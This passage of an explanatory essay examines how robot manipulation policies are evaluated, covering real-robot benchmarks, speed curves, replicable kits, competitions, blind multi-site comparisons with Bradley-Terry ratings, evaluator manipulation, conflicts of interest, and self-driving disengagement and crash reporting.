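Chen and colleagues also checked whether their site gives repeatable results by testing three policies three times each on all 18 tasks. Each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more, as expected with ten trials each. The overall score is therefore fairly dependable, but a developer's result on a single RoboDojo task is rather noisy.

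RoboDojo also has a simulated benchmark, which uses different tasks. Of the ten policies tested in both settings, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. The difference in tasks may explain some of this gap, but a buyer who had used the simulated ranking to choose policies for real trials would probably have left out InternVLA-A1.

### Who places the objects

A site can use the same robot and objects every day and still get inconsistent results, because a person puts the objects back before each trial. Yakefu and colleagues write that a policy's measured success rate on a single task can change from 0% to 100% between test runs.

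One study compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. The first group had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to reproduce the starting positions from them. The second group had only read the task instructions, and their results were the least stable because they sometimes chose positions that the policy handled unusually well or badly. The third group, the policy's own developers, got higher success rates. As they ran trials, they learned where the robot tended to succeed and put the objects there, although their placements looked random.

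Like Toyota's researchers, RoboChallenge and RoboDojo have the tester position the objects to match a picture laid over the live camera image. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the policy. Yakefu and colleagues found this method more stable than using experienced testers, but it doesn't control for changes in daylight or for cameras drifting over the months.

### PhAIL: speed compared with a person

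Most of these benchmarks report whether a robot finished the task, but a buyer also needs to know how long it took. PhAIL, a public leaderboard run by the company Positronic Robotics, measures both. Its station has a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and two cameras, and the arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins.

Arkhangelskiy, who works at Positronic, fine-tuned four policies on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. A scheduler picked a policy at random for each trial. The operator didn't know which one was running and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. The results cover about 600 trials of the policies and 396 in which a person teleoperated the same arm.

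PhAIL's basic measure is a curve. If $T$ is the time that the robot takes to move one object, the curve is

$$F(t)=\Pr(T\le t),$$

the share of objects moved within $t$ seconds. If the robot drops an object out of reach, $T$ counts as infinite, so an unreliable robot's curve levels off below 1 however long it gets. If time runs out while the robot is still trying, the evaluator knows only that $T$ is longer than the time so far. A standard formula from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, handles such cases:

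$$\hat F(t)=1-\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

$d_i$ is the number of objects moved at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of attempts still unfinished just before $t_i$. An attempt stopped by the time limit counts toward $n_i$ until the cutoff, and an attempt in which the object is lost counts toward every $n_i$.

Many capability claims correspond to a single point on such a curve. The dishwasher claim, for example, is that $F(30\text{ minutes})$ is at least 0.9. A household that can wait an hour, or only 15 minutes, could read the value for its own time limit off the same curve.

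To get one number for speed, Arkhangelskiy computes an average time per object, with anything longer than 240 seconds counted as 240:

$$\int_0^{240}\big(1-F(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The person averaged 10.5 seconds. GR00T N1.6 averaged 77.2 and π0.5 77.7, so the best policies took about seven times as long as a person using the same arm. ACT, a smaller policy without language instructions, averaged 100.9 seconds, and SmolVLA averaged 165.8. Lost objects explain only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest is slowness. π0.5 dropped 4.2% of objects out of reach, and at 240 seconds each they account for about 10 of its 77.7 seconds.

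The curves also show how much a ranking can depend on the measure. GR00T moved the largest share of objects within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT). π0.5 was best when speed relative to the person was averaged over the four kinds of object. ACT had the best chance of beating the person's time on a single object, because its successful attempts were quick. Three developers could each have claimed first place from the same trials, but publishing the curves makes such claims much harder to sustain.

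Comparing whole curves can also take fewer trials than comparing success rates. Arkhangelskiy's test finds the largest vertical gap between two policies' curves for each kind of object and averages the four gaps. With 25 to 30 trials per object, this test could usually distinguish ACT from each of the two leaders, but comparing the share of objects moved within 30 or 60 seconds could not. No test distinguished the leaders from each other.

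Positronic has a commercial interest in robotics, and it chose the task, trained the policies and scored the trials. It used each policy's default training settings, so the policies' own developers might have got better results. PhAIL addresses such doubts with a public record, where anyone can open any trial and see the video alongside the arm's movements, the commands it received and the time of each placement. One weakness in the scoring is that a single reviewer, who could tell the policies apart, set the timings by hand in about 42% of trials. Outsiders can still recount the spoons themselves, which most robotics companies don't allow.

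### Kits that other labs can rebuild

A lab that doesn't trust a central site, or doesn't want to wait for it, can build the test itself if someone has published the design. NIST, the US standards institute, designed standard task boards for assembly skills such as inserting pegs and routing cables. FurnitureBench is a similar test for furniture assembly, and its parts carry printed markers so that labs can place them consistently. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that FurnitureBench needs expensive hardware and a lot of work to reproduce.

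Their own kit costs about $1,050. It consists of an SO-101 arm, two cameras, some household objects and a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. A newcomer put one together within an hour. The kit comes with 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, such as folding a towel and opening a toy oven, and with pictures of 90 starting scenes. Fifty of the scenes resemble the demonstrations, and the other 40 change something, such as an object's colour.

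Huang and colleagues then tested whether a second copy of the kit gives the same results. Someone who had never used the kit built the copy at another location, and the team ran four of the same policies on both. Across five familiar tasks, the average success rate was 49% on the original and 48% on the copy. Across three tasks with changed objects, it was 55% on the original and 50% on the copy.

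This is encouraging, but the test was small. Each policy had only five trials per task, so the familiar-task averages rest on 100 trials per site. Even if those trials were independent, the margin of error on the one-point difference would be about 14 points. For a single policy, with 25 trials per site, it would be about 25 points. The team also chose the tasks that had gone best on the original kit. Some of those had probably gone well by luck, so we would expect slightly lower scores on the copy even if the kits were identical. The results rule out a huge difference between the two kits, but they don't justify treating 70% at one lab and 60% at another as a real gap.

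Wang and colleagues designed UMI-Bench so that other labs could rebuild it. A transparent grid of five-centimetre squares on the table shows them where to place each object. The benchmark has ten tasks, tests each policy in 50 trials per task, and uses about 20,000 demonstrations.

A kit standardises the objects, but it doesn't prove that a lab followed the rules or reported every trial. ManipulationNet tries to fix this by having labs run the trials but not judge them. Labs receive the same objects, such as a clear plastic board with holes for steel pegs, and test their own robots on them. They start each trial with a program that immediately registers it on a central server, and each lab gets a limited number of trials in a given period.

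The server then sends a random code, which the lab must show to a separate camera. At random moments during the trial, the server requests a digital fingerprint of the current video frame, a short string that would change if anyone altered the image. Afterwards the lab uploads the full video, and judges check it against the fingerprints before scoring it. A lab therefore can't submit an old recording or edit out a failure.

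A lab can still keep a failed result private, because ManipulationNet publishes verified results only with the participant's consent. Publishing the number of registered trials for every lab, including those that withhold their scores, would solve much of this problem. The video fingerprints show when a video was made, but not whether a person was controlling the robot.

### Competitions

A competition puts every robot on the same course in front of judges, so teams can't hide failed attempts. Chen, Kimble and colleagues consider this the main strength of competitions, but note that the travel and equipment required exclude many teams, and that the conditions are hard to recreate afterward.

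Competitions differ in how they treat remote control. In the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots had an hour to complete eight disaster-response tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve and cutting through a wall. Teams could steer their robots from a distance, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, deliberately degraded the connection, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A robot that needed constant steering would lose time, so the rule rewarded autonomy without requiring judges to work out whether the robot or its operator was in control.

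At the World Humanoid Robot Games, which Beijing first hosted in August 2025, the football robots played autonomously, while people steered the kickboxers and many of the runners. A kickboxing medal is therefore evidence that a robot has good balance and sturdy joints, but not that it can choose its own tactics.

Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026 allowed remote control but penalised it. A remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor ran the fastest time, about 48 minutes, but the title went to another Honor robot that navigated by itself and took just over 50. Any penalty above about 5% would have reversed their order. Unlike DARPA's blackouts, a time penalty works only if the organisers can tell which robots are remotely controlled.

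A win on a known day is good evidence that the robot could do the task under those rules, with that amount of human help, but much weaker evidence of reliability. In the DARPA finals, each team had two runs, and only the better one counted. News coverage also tends to focus on the winner, which creates the same selection problem as a video showing only the best take. If ten teams enter and each robot has an independent 30% chance of completing the course, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed ($1-0.7^{10}$). To judge a robot's reliability, a reader needs the results of all its runs, and ideally of its previous competitions too.

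### Training for the test

The main objection to fixed tests is that they cover few tasks and developers can train for them. Developers do train for them, and most of these benchmarks supply demonstrations for that purpose. The score therefore measures how well a policy learns a known task at a known table. That might be what a factory wants to know if it plans to train a robot for one workstation, but a household needs to know how well a robot will work in a kitchen it wasn't trained in.

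The results for π0.5, which had the best average on all five of these tests, show how much a score depends on the test.

| Test | Tasks | Trials of π0.5 | Demonstrations per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | 30 | 300 | Up to 1,000 | 43% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | 18 | 180 | 100 | 13% |
| ArmnetBench | 12 | 359 | 50 | 48% |
| VLA-REPLICA, familiar scenes | 10 | 50 | 50 | 54% |
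| UMI-Bench | 10 | 500 | 1,600 to 3,000 | 24% |

First place varied much less between tests than the success rate did. A developer could accurately report a real-robot benchmark success rate of either 54% or 13% for π0.5, depending on the test, so either figure means little unless the test is named.

One way organisers can make training for the test less effective is to hide part of it. RoboChallenge always uses the same starting scenes, and Yakefu and colleagues concede that policies could overfit to them, though they say they haven't seen it happen. RoboDojo also publishes its main scenes, but it checks each official entry on hidden ones. This should catch a policy that has memorised where the objects are, but not one that can do only RoboDojo's 18 tasks, because the hidden scenes use the same tasks. DARPA went further and included a surprise task. In ManipulationNet's cable test, the server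 reveals the required route only after the trial has begun.

Evaluators can also change the objects and their positions to measure how much a policy depends on familiar conditions. In UMI-Bench, the average progress score of three policies was 59.6% when objects and layouts were both familiar. It fell to 53.5% with new objects, 45.3% with new layouts or motion, and 40.2% with both. Demonstrating a robot on unfamiliar mugs in the usual place is therefore an easier test than moving familiar mugs to new places.

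Changes to the task itself can be harder still for policies. The VLA-REPLICA demonstrations include lifting a bowl or pressing a button one or three times. When Huang and colleagues asked for two, four or five repetitions, seven policies together succeeded in 1 of 70 trials. Even with the numbers used in the demonstrations, they succeeded in only 8 of 70.

Organisers can also renew the tasks regularly, as the RoboDojo team plans to do, but then new scores are not comparable with old ones unless someone reruns the old policies. Chen, Kimble and colleagues instead want tests with a wide enough range of difficulty to stay useful. Their peg board has holes with clearances from 3 millimetres down to 0.02 millimetres, so a robot that masters the loose holes can still be tested on tighter ones.

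Even with these measures, a single site would not be enough to test the dishwasher claim, which is about homes across a city. A site could hide the loads, change the crockery every week and run a thousand trials, but all of them would be in one kitchen. If results from the same kitchen had a correlation of 0.2, those trials would give only about as much information as five independent ones. Testing such a claim requires trials in many places, and *RoboArena* (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues both spread theirs across separate sites.

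## Blind comparisons across many sites

When evaluators spread trials over many places, they can no longer compare raw success rates. A policy that succeeds at 40% of its tasks in a cluttered dormitory may be better than one that succeeds at 60% in a tidy office. Distributed tests therefore compare policies only within the same room. Two policies attempt the same task one after the other, and a statistical model combines many of these comparisons into a ranking.

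RB2, a benchmark from 2021, was an early attempt to compare policies across labs. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it ran trials in several labs, used the same task definitions in each, and combined the labs' rankings instead of their raw scores. But researchers had to retrain the policies for every new lab and task, so RB2 covered few of either. Newer policies can at least attempt a task in an unfamiliar room without retraining, which is enough to compare them.

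### How RoboArena runs a comparison

RoboArena began with volunteers at seven universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea. They all use the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table. *RoboArena* describes the procedure:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for a comparison. The server picks two policies at random and sends the network addresses of the computers running them, without their names.
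2. The evaluator puts the robot wherever they like, arranges some objects and writes an instruction.
3. The evaluator runs the first policy until it finishes or time runs out, puts everything back as closely as possible, and runs the second.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which one they preferred and explains why.

Evaluators decide for themselves what makes a policy preferable. In 11% of comparisons, their preference didn't match the progress scores, sometimes because the scores were equal. In one such case, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try. Preferences therefore reflect speed and smoothness, which progress scores don't measure, but they also reflect the evaluator's taste.

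As an incentive, volunteers earn a credit toward a comparison of their own policy for each comparison they run. Developers run their policies on their own computers, which requires the same trust as at RoboChallenge. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained tester tries it out, ready to stop the robot if it looks likely to break something.

### From comparisons to ratings

The usual way to turn such contests into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a single number for its ability, $\theta_i$. The chance that policy A beats policy B depends only on the difference:

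$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If policy A's ability is 1 and policy B's is 0, A should win 73% of the time. Software finds the abilities that make the recorded results most likely, so it can rank two policies that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same other policies.

This model treats every contest as equally informative, which is a poor fit for robots. If the task is to thread a needle, both policies will almost certainly fail, and the result will reveal little about which is better. The RoboArena team therefore sorts tasks into groups, indexed by $t$, and uses

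$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_t \nu_t\;\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\big).$$

$\nu_t$ is the share of tasks in group $t$, and $\tau_t$ is their difficulty. $\psi_{A,t}$ is positive if A is unusually good at those tasks, for example because it handles cloth well. The product is the probability that A succeeds and B fails.

If the same two policies, A and B, have abilities of 1 and 0 and no special talents, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 50% on a task of difficulty 0. A alone succeeds in 37% of contests, B alone in 13%, and they get the same result in the other half. On a task of difficulty 3, those shares fall to 11% and 4%, and both policies fail 84% of the time. The plain model would tend to treat these shared failures as evidence that the two policies are about equally good, whereas the extended model can attribute them to the task's difficulty.

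The software infers the groups from the pattern of results, without being told which tasks are hard, and by default it uses 60 of them. With seven policies, that means estimating over 500 adjustable numbers from only 612 comparisons. The method includes penalties that keep most of these numbers small, but the estimated difficulty of any one group must still be little more than a guess. The estimates of the policies' overall abilities are more reliable because they draw on all the data.

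### How accurate the rankings are

To check the rankings, the team had the evaluator run the other five policies on the same task after each of the 612 comparisons. Every policy therefore attempted every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The team then ranked the policies by average progress score to approximate the correct ranking.

It then compared two less laborious methods with this reference ranking. One used only the 612 blind comparisons. The other was a conventional test from earlier research, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The blind comparisons matched the reference ranking significantly better, and the model that accounts for task difficulty did better than plain Bradley-Terry. About 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good ranking, while the conventional test needs 308 trials for seven policies.

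Some of this advantage comes from the study's design. The reference ranking uses the same rooms, tasks and evaluators as the blind comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 trials are those comparisons. The conventional test used other tasks, so it was bound to agree less with that ranking. Still, the result supports the team's main point that 17 tasks in a few places are a weak basis for ranking a policy that is supposed to work on all sorts of tasks.

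The network has kept growing. RoboArena released its recordings in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a listing by a company that sells robot training data, lists 3,883 evaluation sessions with 10,783 trials in the public dataset as of 17 July 2026. Each trial includes video and a record of the robot's movements, so outsiders can check the scoring.

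### RoboColosseum: paid operators and more robots

RoboArena depends on volunteers and uses one type of robot. RoboColosseum, whose first results came out in November 2026, hires full-time operators and uses four types. In its open track, where policies get no training for the task, the operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October. The sites included offices, libraries, parks, food courts, homes and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

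As in RoboArena, the operator makes up a task from whatever is at hand and doesn't know which two systems are running. After some initial comparisons, the server favours pairs where another comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. Nguyen and colleagues found that 400 to 500 comparisons chosen this way gave about 90% agreement with the final ranking. Random pairing took roughly 1,000 to reach the same level.

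Besides five VLAs, the study tested three general AI models that were not built to control robots: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. At each step, the model received the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction, and replied with the next position for the arm. Each trial allowed at most 30 steps. The operator decided whether the trial succeeded, even if the model reported that the task was finished.

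The general models did surprisingly well. In 901 contests between a general model and a VLA, the general model got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and 242 were tied. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of their VLA opponents by 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of progress on average, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. (Blinding is weaker in these contests. A general model has to wait for a reply over the internet before every move, so an operator can probably guess from the pauses which kind of system is running.)

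RoboColosseum's rating also accounts for difficulty, but in a different way. The chance that policy $p$ succeeds at task $t$ is

$$q_{p,t}=\sigma(\theta_p-\beta_t),$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability and $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty. The model uses each policy's success or failure, not the operator's preference. If both policies succeed, the task was probably easy, and if both fail, it was probably hard. Plain Bradley-Terry would record a tie either way.

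Each of the 5,699 comparisons had its own task, so two results are all that the model knows about most of them. To fill the gap, operators rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the model uses the rating as a starting estimate:

$$\beta_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\tau^2)\quad\text{for a task rated }k,\qquad \mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_{10}.$$

The typical difficulty $\mu_k$ must rise with the rating, but the data determine by how much. Difficulty varies among tasks with the same rating, with spread $\tau$, so the results can move a task's estimated difficulty away from the typical value.

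For the leaderboard, the team converts each policy's estimated ability to a scale like chess ratings, $R_p=1500+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_p$. A policy rated 1600 has an ability of 0.58, which gives it a 64% chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 0 and a 19% chance on a task of difficulty 2.

Operators record the difficulty rating along with the results, which is a weakness because someone who has just watched two robots fail to hang up a towel may well rate the task as hard. This effect may account for part of the drop in success from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Asking for the rating before the first trial would remove the problem without adding work.

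### How stable the rankings are

Nguyen and colleagues tested the open rankings by repeatedly splitting the sites into two random halves and ranking the systems separately on each. They then measured the share of pairs of systems that came out in the same order in both halves, which would be 50% by chance.

They also compared the open ranking of the five VLAs with their ranking in the fine-tuning track, where each policy first trained on demonstrations of the tasks.

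| Robot | Pairs in the same order in both halves of the sites | VLA pairs in the same order after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | about 85% | 3 of 10 |
| Two-armed rig | about 85% | 6 of 10 |
| SO-101 arm | 59% | 4 of 10 |

For the Franka and the two-armed rig, the open ranking stays mostly the same when the sites change, although about one pair in seven swaps places. For the cheap SO-101, the ranking from one half of the sites predicts the ranking from the other half only slightly better than chance. First place on the SO-101 is therefore weak evidence that a developer's system is better than the others, at least until the network collects more data.

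The Franka results show that a ranking can be stable and still predict little else. π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the open track but first after fine-tuning. G0.5, another VLA, fell from second place to last. These reversals can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because there were only five policies and the two tracks differ in tasks, starting versions and scoring. But the open ranking would have badly misled a factory that plans to train a robot for one job.

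The ranking also depends on the robot. GR00T N1.7 ranked first on the SO-101 but fourth on the Franka. Agreement among the four robots' fine-tuning rankings was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical).

### Being best doesn't mean being reliable

A rating only describes how a policy compares with others. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to every policy's ability doesn't change any prediction, because predictions depend only on differences in ability. Suppose one pair of policies succeeds at 10% and 25% of tasks, and another pair at 75% and 90%. On the chess-like scale, both pairs are 191 points apart. A buyer who sees only the gap can't tell whether the better policy usually succeeds or usually fails.

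RoboColosseum shows that a system can rank first and still fail most of its attempts. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five VLAs in all six task categories, which ranged from picking things up to using tools. Its expected score against an average opponent was between 58% and 77%, counting a tie as half a win. Yet its success rate was only between 6% and 13%, and no other system exceeded 13%.

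The humanoid policies did worse, failing all 625 trials across five household tasks, which included hanging up keys and folding a towel as well as the task with the plate and the dish rack. The study can still rank the policies by average progress, which ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, but even the top-ranked policy never completed a task. In the plate task, walking forward was the first of five steps, so a robot that did only that would have scored 20%.

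The records behind the ranking can confirm or refute a claim like "nine times in ten", which the ranking itself cannot, because both networks score each policy's trial separately. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that RoboColosseum's partners plan to publish every trial, including the failures. An outsider could then use a rule fixed in advance to select the trials that match a claim, and count the successes.

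There may well be enough trials for this. The open comparisons produced 11,398 trials. If the eight systems had equal shares, spread evenly over the 124 sites, each would have about 1,425. At a correlation of 0.2 between trials at the same site, those would be worth about 460 independent ones, while a robot with a true success rate of 95% needs about 180 to have a good chance of confirming a 90% claim. (The real shares are uneven, and a claim about one kind of task could use only some of the trials.)

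The main obstacle is choosing which places and tasks to average over. The dishwasher claim is about homes picked at random from a city, while the open tasks are whatever an operator thought of that day and considered feasible. A 13% success rate on those tasks would refute a claim that the robot succeeds at nine in ten tasks operators come up with, but nobody makes that claim. To test a developer's actual claim, the network, which already has the robots and staff, would have to draw places and tasks at random from the population the claim describes.

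The fine-tuning track has properly defined tasks but too few trials. Of 100 pairings of a policy with a task, eight had successes in all 25 trials. In one of these, π0.5 used the two-armed rig to sweep tissues into a dustpan. Confirming a claim of at least 90% success requires 29 successes in 29 trials, so even these perfect scores are four trials short.

### Letting evaluators choose the tasks

Evaluators in these networks can choose their own tasks, which is both the main attraction of the networks and the main complaint against them. Developers can't train for a task that nobody has thought of yet, and evaluators try things that a committee might leave out. For example, one RoboArena evaluator gave a policy the instruction "do absolutely nothing", and the robot moved anyway.

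The drawback is that the ranking depends on which tasks evaluators find interesting or convenient. If they mostly ask robots to put cups in bowls, the policy that does this best will rank first. The difficulty terms adjust for how hard each task is, but they can't show how policies would perform on tasks that nobody tried. Having many evaluators helps, provided they don't all use the same objects.

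Free choice also makes it hard to tell why a policy failed. If a robot does worse in a dim dormitory than in a bright office, the cause could be the light, the table, the objects or the instruction. *RoboArena* acknowledges this and recommends smaller tests that change one condition at a time. RoboColosseum's fine-tuning track fixes the tasks and the training data, but it lets object positions and surroundings vary within limits, so it doesn't isolate single causes either.

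### Dishonest evaluators

When the RoboArena paper came out in 2025, the team had not tested what would happen if evaluators cheated, for example by entering random preferences. It expected blinding and the number of independent evaluators to give some protection. Pertsch (2026), one of RoboArena's lead developers, wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the team had seen evidence of manipulation over the previous few weeks, partly thanks to tips from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

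The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often failed to complete the evaluations the server assigned them. It doesn't identify the teams or the missing comparisons, but selectively dropping comparisons would be an effective way to cheat. If a policy wins half of its 100 contests and a friendly evaluator abandons half of the losing ones, the record shows 50 wins and 25 losses. Without entering a false score, the evaluator has raised the policy's win rate from 50% to 67%, which is worth about 120 points on the chess-like scale.

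Blinding should prevent this, because an evaluator who doesn't know which policy is losing can't protect it. But RoboArena's evaluators receive the addresses of the computers that run the policies, and developers host their own policies. A team that both competes and evaluates could recognise its own address or notice that its server had become busy. Routing all traffic through the central server would hide the address, but the team could still notice the activity on its server. It would be safer never to assign a team its own policy to evaluate.

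RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons, which warns readers that their results are uncertain. The mark doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a new policy will naturally have few. The server could also publish how many comparisons each team started and finished, which would make selective quitting visible.

RoboColosseum's paid operators have less reason to leave work unfinished and usually have no policy of their own in the contest. But they work for the organisers, so an outsider has to trust one employer instead of many separate universities. An auditor unconnected with the project could rescore a random sample of the videos.

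Developers can also game a ranking without altering the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous language models in the same way, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied that any substantial gain in score has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

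Choosing the best version is ordinary product development if the versions really differ in quality, but if they are about equally good, the best score is mostly luck, as with the best of ten checkpoints. Robot trials cost too much for anyone to test 27 versions casually, but free evaluation hours and credits will make this cheaper. The remedy, as for checkpoints, is to start the count from zero once the developer has chosen a version.

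### Founders with something at stake

Few people can build a network of robots, and most of them also build policies. Nvidia co-developed RoboArena with Stanford and Berkeley, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. In June 2026 the Chinese company Spirit AI took first place. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reports that Spirit AI called its model the first from China to top the leaderboard. It is mildly reassuring that Nvidia evidently couldn't, or didn't, use its role in the benchmark to stay in first place.

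Physical Intelligence has a less obvious interest in the results. Its cofounder Sergey Levine is one of RoboArena's senior authors, and the strongest policy in the first study was a version of the company's π0. Pertsch was also lead author of the paper that introduced that version.

RoboColosseum has a similar overlap. Its founding members are a lab at the National University of Singapore, the Singapore Embodied AI Centre, Hugging Face and BitRobot, and a National Robotics Programme grant funds it. The author lists of the RoboColosseum study and MolmoAct2 share five names, including that of the corresponding author, Jiafei Duan. MolmoAct2 led the VLAs in every category of open task. For two of the robots, all the VLAs in the open track had trained on datasets made for MolmoAct2. In the fine-tuning track, which used fresh demonstrations, MolmoAct2 didn't come first on any of the four robots.

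This pattern doesn't prove bias, because the operators worked blind, the other policies had the same data, and MolmoAct2 may simply be better at tasks it wasn't trained on. But a policy could well have an advantage on data its own developers collected with it in mind, and blinding the operators doesn't remove that advantage. The team publishes the demonstrations and code, so rivals can check for it by retraining the policies on other data.

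### Claims that a robot can't do something

All of the claims so far have been about what a robot can do, but sometimes people want to establish what it can't do. A maker might assure parents that its robot can't open a medicine bottle, or a critic might say that current humanoids can't fold a towel. One success under fair conditions is enough to prove that a robot can do a task. Claims that it can't are much harder to confirm, because it might still succeed under conditions nobody has tried.

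A policy that fails all 25 trials could still have a true success rate of up to 11% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 failures in a row. Even then, a robot with a success rate just below 1% would succeed at least once on most days if it made 100 attempts a day.

A published success rate of 0% can also rest on less evidence than it seems to. RoboColosseum's operators halted the drawer trials of LingBot-VLA v2, another of the five VLAs, after one attempt, and the team scored the other 24 as failures. That is a sensible penalty for a policy that endangers the equipment, but the resulting 0% isn't evidence that the policy could never do the task.

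The larger problem is that a failure may come from how people prepared the system. π0.5 finished last on the Franka in the open track, but after fine-tuning it scored 84%, the best result on that arm. Even allowing for the change of tasks, this shows that it is risky to treat a poor result without training as the limit of what a policy can do.

Nguyen and colleagues could themselves have wrongly reported that Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 couldn't learn the tasks. Their first attempt at fine-tuning it trained only the part of the network that generates movements, with too few updates, and the policy ended up predicting the same thing every time. They then changed the method, and in the published results GR00T averaged 42% on the Franka.

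Similar doubts apply to other failures in the study. The general AI models had only 30 calls per trial, medium reasoning effort and no examples, so they might do better in a less restrictive test. The humanoid's 625 failures are evidence about the five policies as trained, not about whether the Unitree G1's body can do the tasks, since people wearing a headset steered the same type of robot through 100 demonstrations of each one.

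Incentives make this worse. A developer who wants to show that a robot can do something will keep improving the setup until it works, while one who wants to show that it can't, perhaps to reassure a regulator, can stop at the first failure. An outsider should therefore ask who tried to make the robot succeed, how hard they tried, and whether they stood to gain from success.

A claim with stated limits is better than "it can't." For the humanoid and the plate, the evidence supports the claim that GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations with its official method, racks a plate less than 12% of the time in kitchens like the ones in the test. That claim would still hold if a team got the robot to succeed with more demonstrations or a better training method.

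## Records from robots and vehicles in service

RoboColosseum's operators ran 11,398 open trials in six weeks, which is a lot for a robotics test but very little compared with what machines do in service. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Records on this scale can reveal failures too rare to turn up in any test. But customers decide where the machines go, companies decide much of what to log, and nobody chooses the conditions to test a particular claim.

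Self-driving cars are the best-documented case, because US regulators require companies to report some of what goes wrong.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report every disengagement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or safety required it, usually so that a test driver could take over. It is tempting to score each company by dividing its miles by its disengagements.

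The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the state's disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies had to judge when safety required a takeover, so one that told its drivers to step in early could look worse than one that let its cars get into dangerous situations. Companies also chose their own test roads. The reports covered only testing in California, so they left out disengagements in Waymo's commercial service and all driving in other states.

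If two companies each report 20 interventions, the counts alone don't show which system performs better, because the companies may have driven different distances on different roads. One might test in San Francisco and the other in Phoenix, where human drivers have far fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Waymo's estimates for the streets it uses.

| | Company A, San Francisco | Company B, Phoenix |
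|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Interventions per 1,000 miles | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 6.71 | 1.95 |
| Intervention rate divided by human crash rate | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Companies A and B had the same number of interventions, but B drove two and a half times as many miles per intervention. If crashes by human drivers are a fair guide to how hard the roads are, A does better once road difficulty is taken into account. They're only a rough guide, since the streets where people crash aren't necessarily the ones where software needs help. Ranking the two companies reliably requires knowing both how many miles their vehicles drove and on which roads.

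In April 2026 California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with other measures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, hard braking, immobilizations and miles driven. An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the driverless car or drives it away. Companies must report hard braking only during testing. Its numerical threshold includes slowing by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, which is harder for a company to dispute than a criterion like "safety required it".

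### Federal crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. It must report a less serious crash in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

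The rules are looser for driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise at all times. Companies don't have to report less serious crashes involving these systems, or crashes that would qualify only because a vehicle was towed. For both kinds of system, a crash counts if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact.

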